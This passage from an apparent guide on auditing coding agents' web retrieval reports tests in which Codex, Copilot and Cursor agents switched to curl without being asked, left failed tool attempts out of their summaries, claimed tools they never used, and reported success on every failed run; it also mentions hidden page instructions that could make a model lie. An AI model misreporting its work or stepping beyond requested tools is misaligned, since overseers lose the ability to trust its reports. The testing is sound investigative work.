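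A company can also lose all its Cowork records because of one setting. If an administrator chooses gRPC as the format for sending the data, sessions in the Code tab use it, but Cowork doesn't support it and sends its records to the same address in another format. If that address accepts only gRPC, the company receives records from Code but none from Cowork, which could look as if nobody had used Cowork. Records from the two have different service names, `claude-code-desktop` and `cowork`, so running a test task in each will show whether both are arriving.

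### What coding agents said about their retrieval

Asking the agent where it got the page would be easier. The Agent Ecosystem Testing project has compared coding agents' answers to such questions with what the agents did.

Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted* describes 261 runs of the Codex desktop app on 13 web addresses, using five models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. In each run, the tester asked the agent to retrieve a page and report its length, whether any of it was missing, and which tools the agent had used. The tester then compared these reports with the tool output and the files the agents had saved.

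In about 180 runs (69%), the agent used `curl`, usually after starting with Codex's web tool. The agent could therefore have used both OpenAI's servers and the laptop's own connection to answer a single request for a page, without the user asking for either.

The agents' summaries often left out problems with the first tool they tried. When agents tried to fetch a large GitHub file with the web tool, 17 of 20 runs got a "Cache Miss" error and no content. The agents didn't investigate the error before switching to `curl`, and they tended to report the tool that had worked. They also underreported missing text. If `curl` had downloaded a whole file, an agent might call the retrieval complete even though the web tool had returned only part of the page. On two sites that build their pages with scripts, the complete download contained none of the article.

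The 69% figure wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because the tester approved the agents' requests to run `curl` and asking for an exact character count gave them a reason to download the raw file. Newer models may also behave differently. But the tests show that an agent can change tools partway through a simple request and give an incomplete account of what it did.

The tester found that old files could also confuse the results. Agents reused filenames from earlier sessions in 42 runs, and one agent probably read a saved copy instead of fetching the page. In the unique-page test, a saved copy would produce a correct answer with no request in the log, much as a provider's cached copy would, so each test needs a new phrase and an empty folder.

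A saved file doesn't always show which tool GitHub's Copilot used. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Copilot-interpreted vs Raw* found that Copilot's fetch tool returned selected excerpts, but that Copilot sometimes used `curl` instead and saved the complete page. Checking that file would confirm a perfect download but wouldn't test the fetch tool. For Cursor, the same group's *Cursor-interpreted vs Raw* compared the model's description with exact file sizes and checksums (short codes that change if a file's contents change).

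An agent's report can be wrong even about which tools it used. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Friction Note* describes a tester who put `@Web` in prompts to Cursor, believing that it triggered a web fetch. It didn't, but Cursor listed `@Web` among the tools it had used, and no one caught the mistake until someone outside the project reviewed the work. Agents in Cascade, another coding product, used a different tool for the same request. When the tester asked why, one said it had no tool called `@web`.

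A model's account of where an action ran is weak evidence, partly because the tool output that the agent loop gives the model may not identify the machine or network the tool used. If a user asks which machine fetched a page, the model can still write a plausible answer based on the tool's name. A hidden instruction on the page could also make the model give a false answer.

*An agent's account of its own work is not evidence* reports a related problem from 160 runs in which agents worked on web pages. After each run, a separate program checked the page against a condition the agent had never seen. Every time an agent failed, it reported success. These tests checked whether the agent finished the task, not where it ran.

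The agent loop's record of tool calls is better evidence than the model's summary because it contains the command or address the model supplied. Investigators should save that record early. In the Codex tests, the desktop app later collapsed or removed some of the reasoning and commands it had displayed in finished sessions, so Agent Ecosystem Testing used screenshots taken during each run as the primary record.
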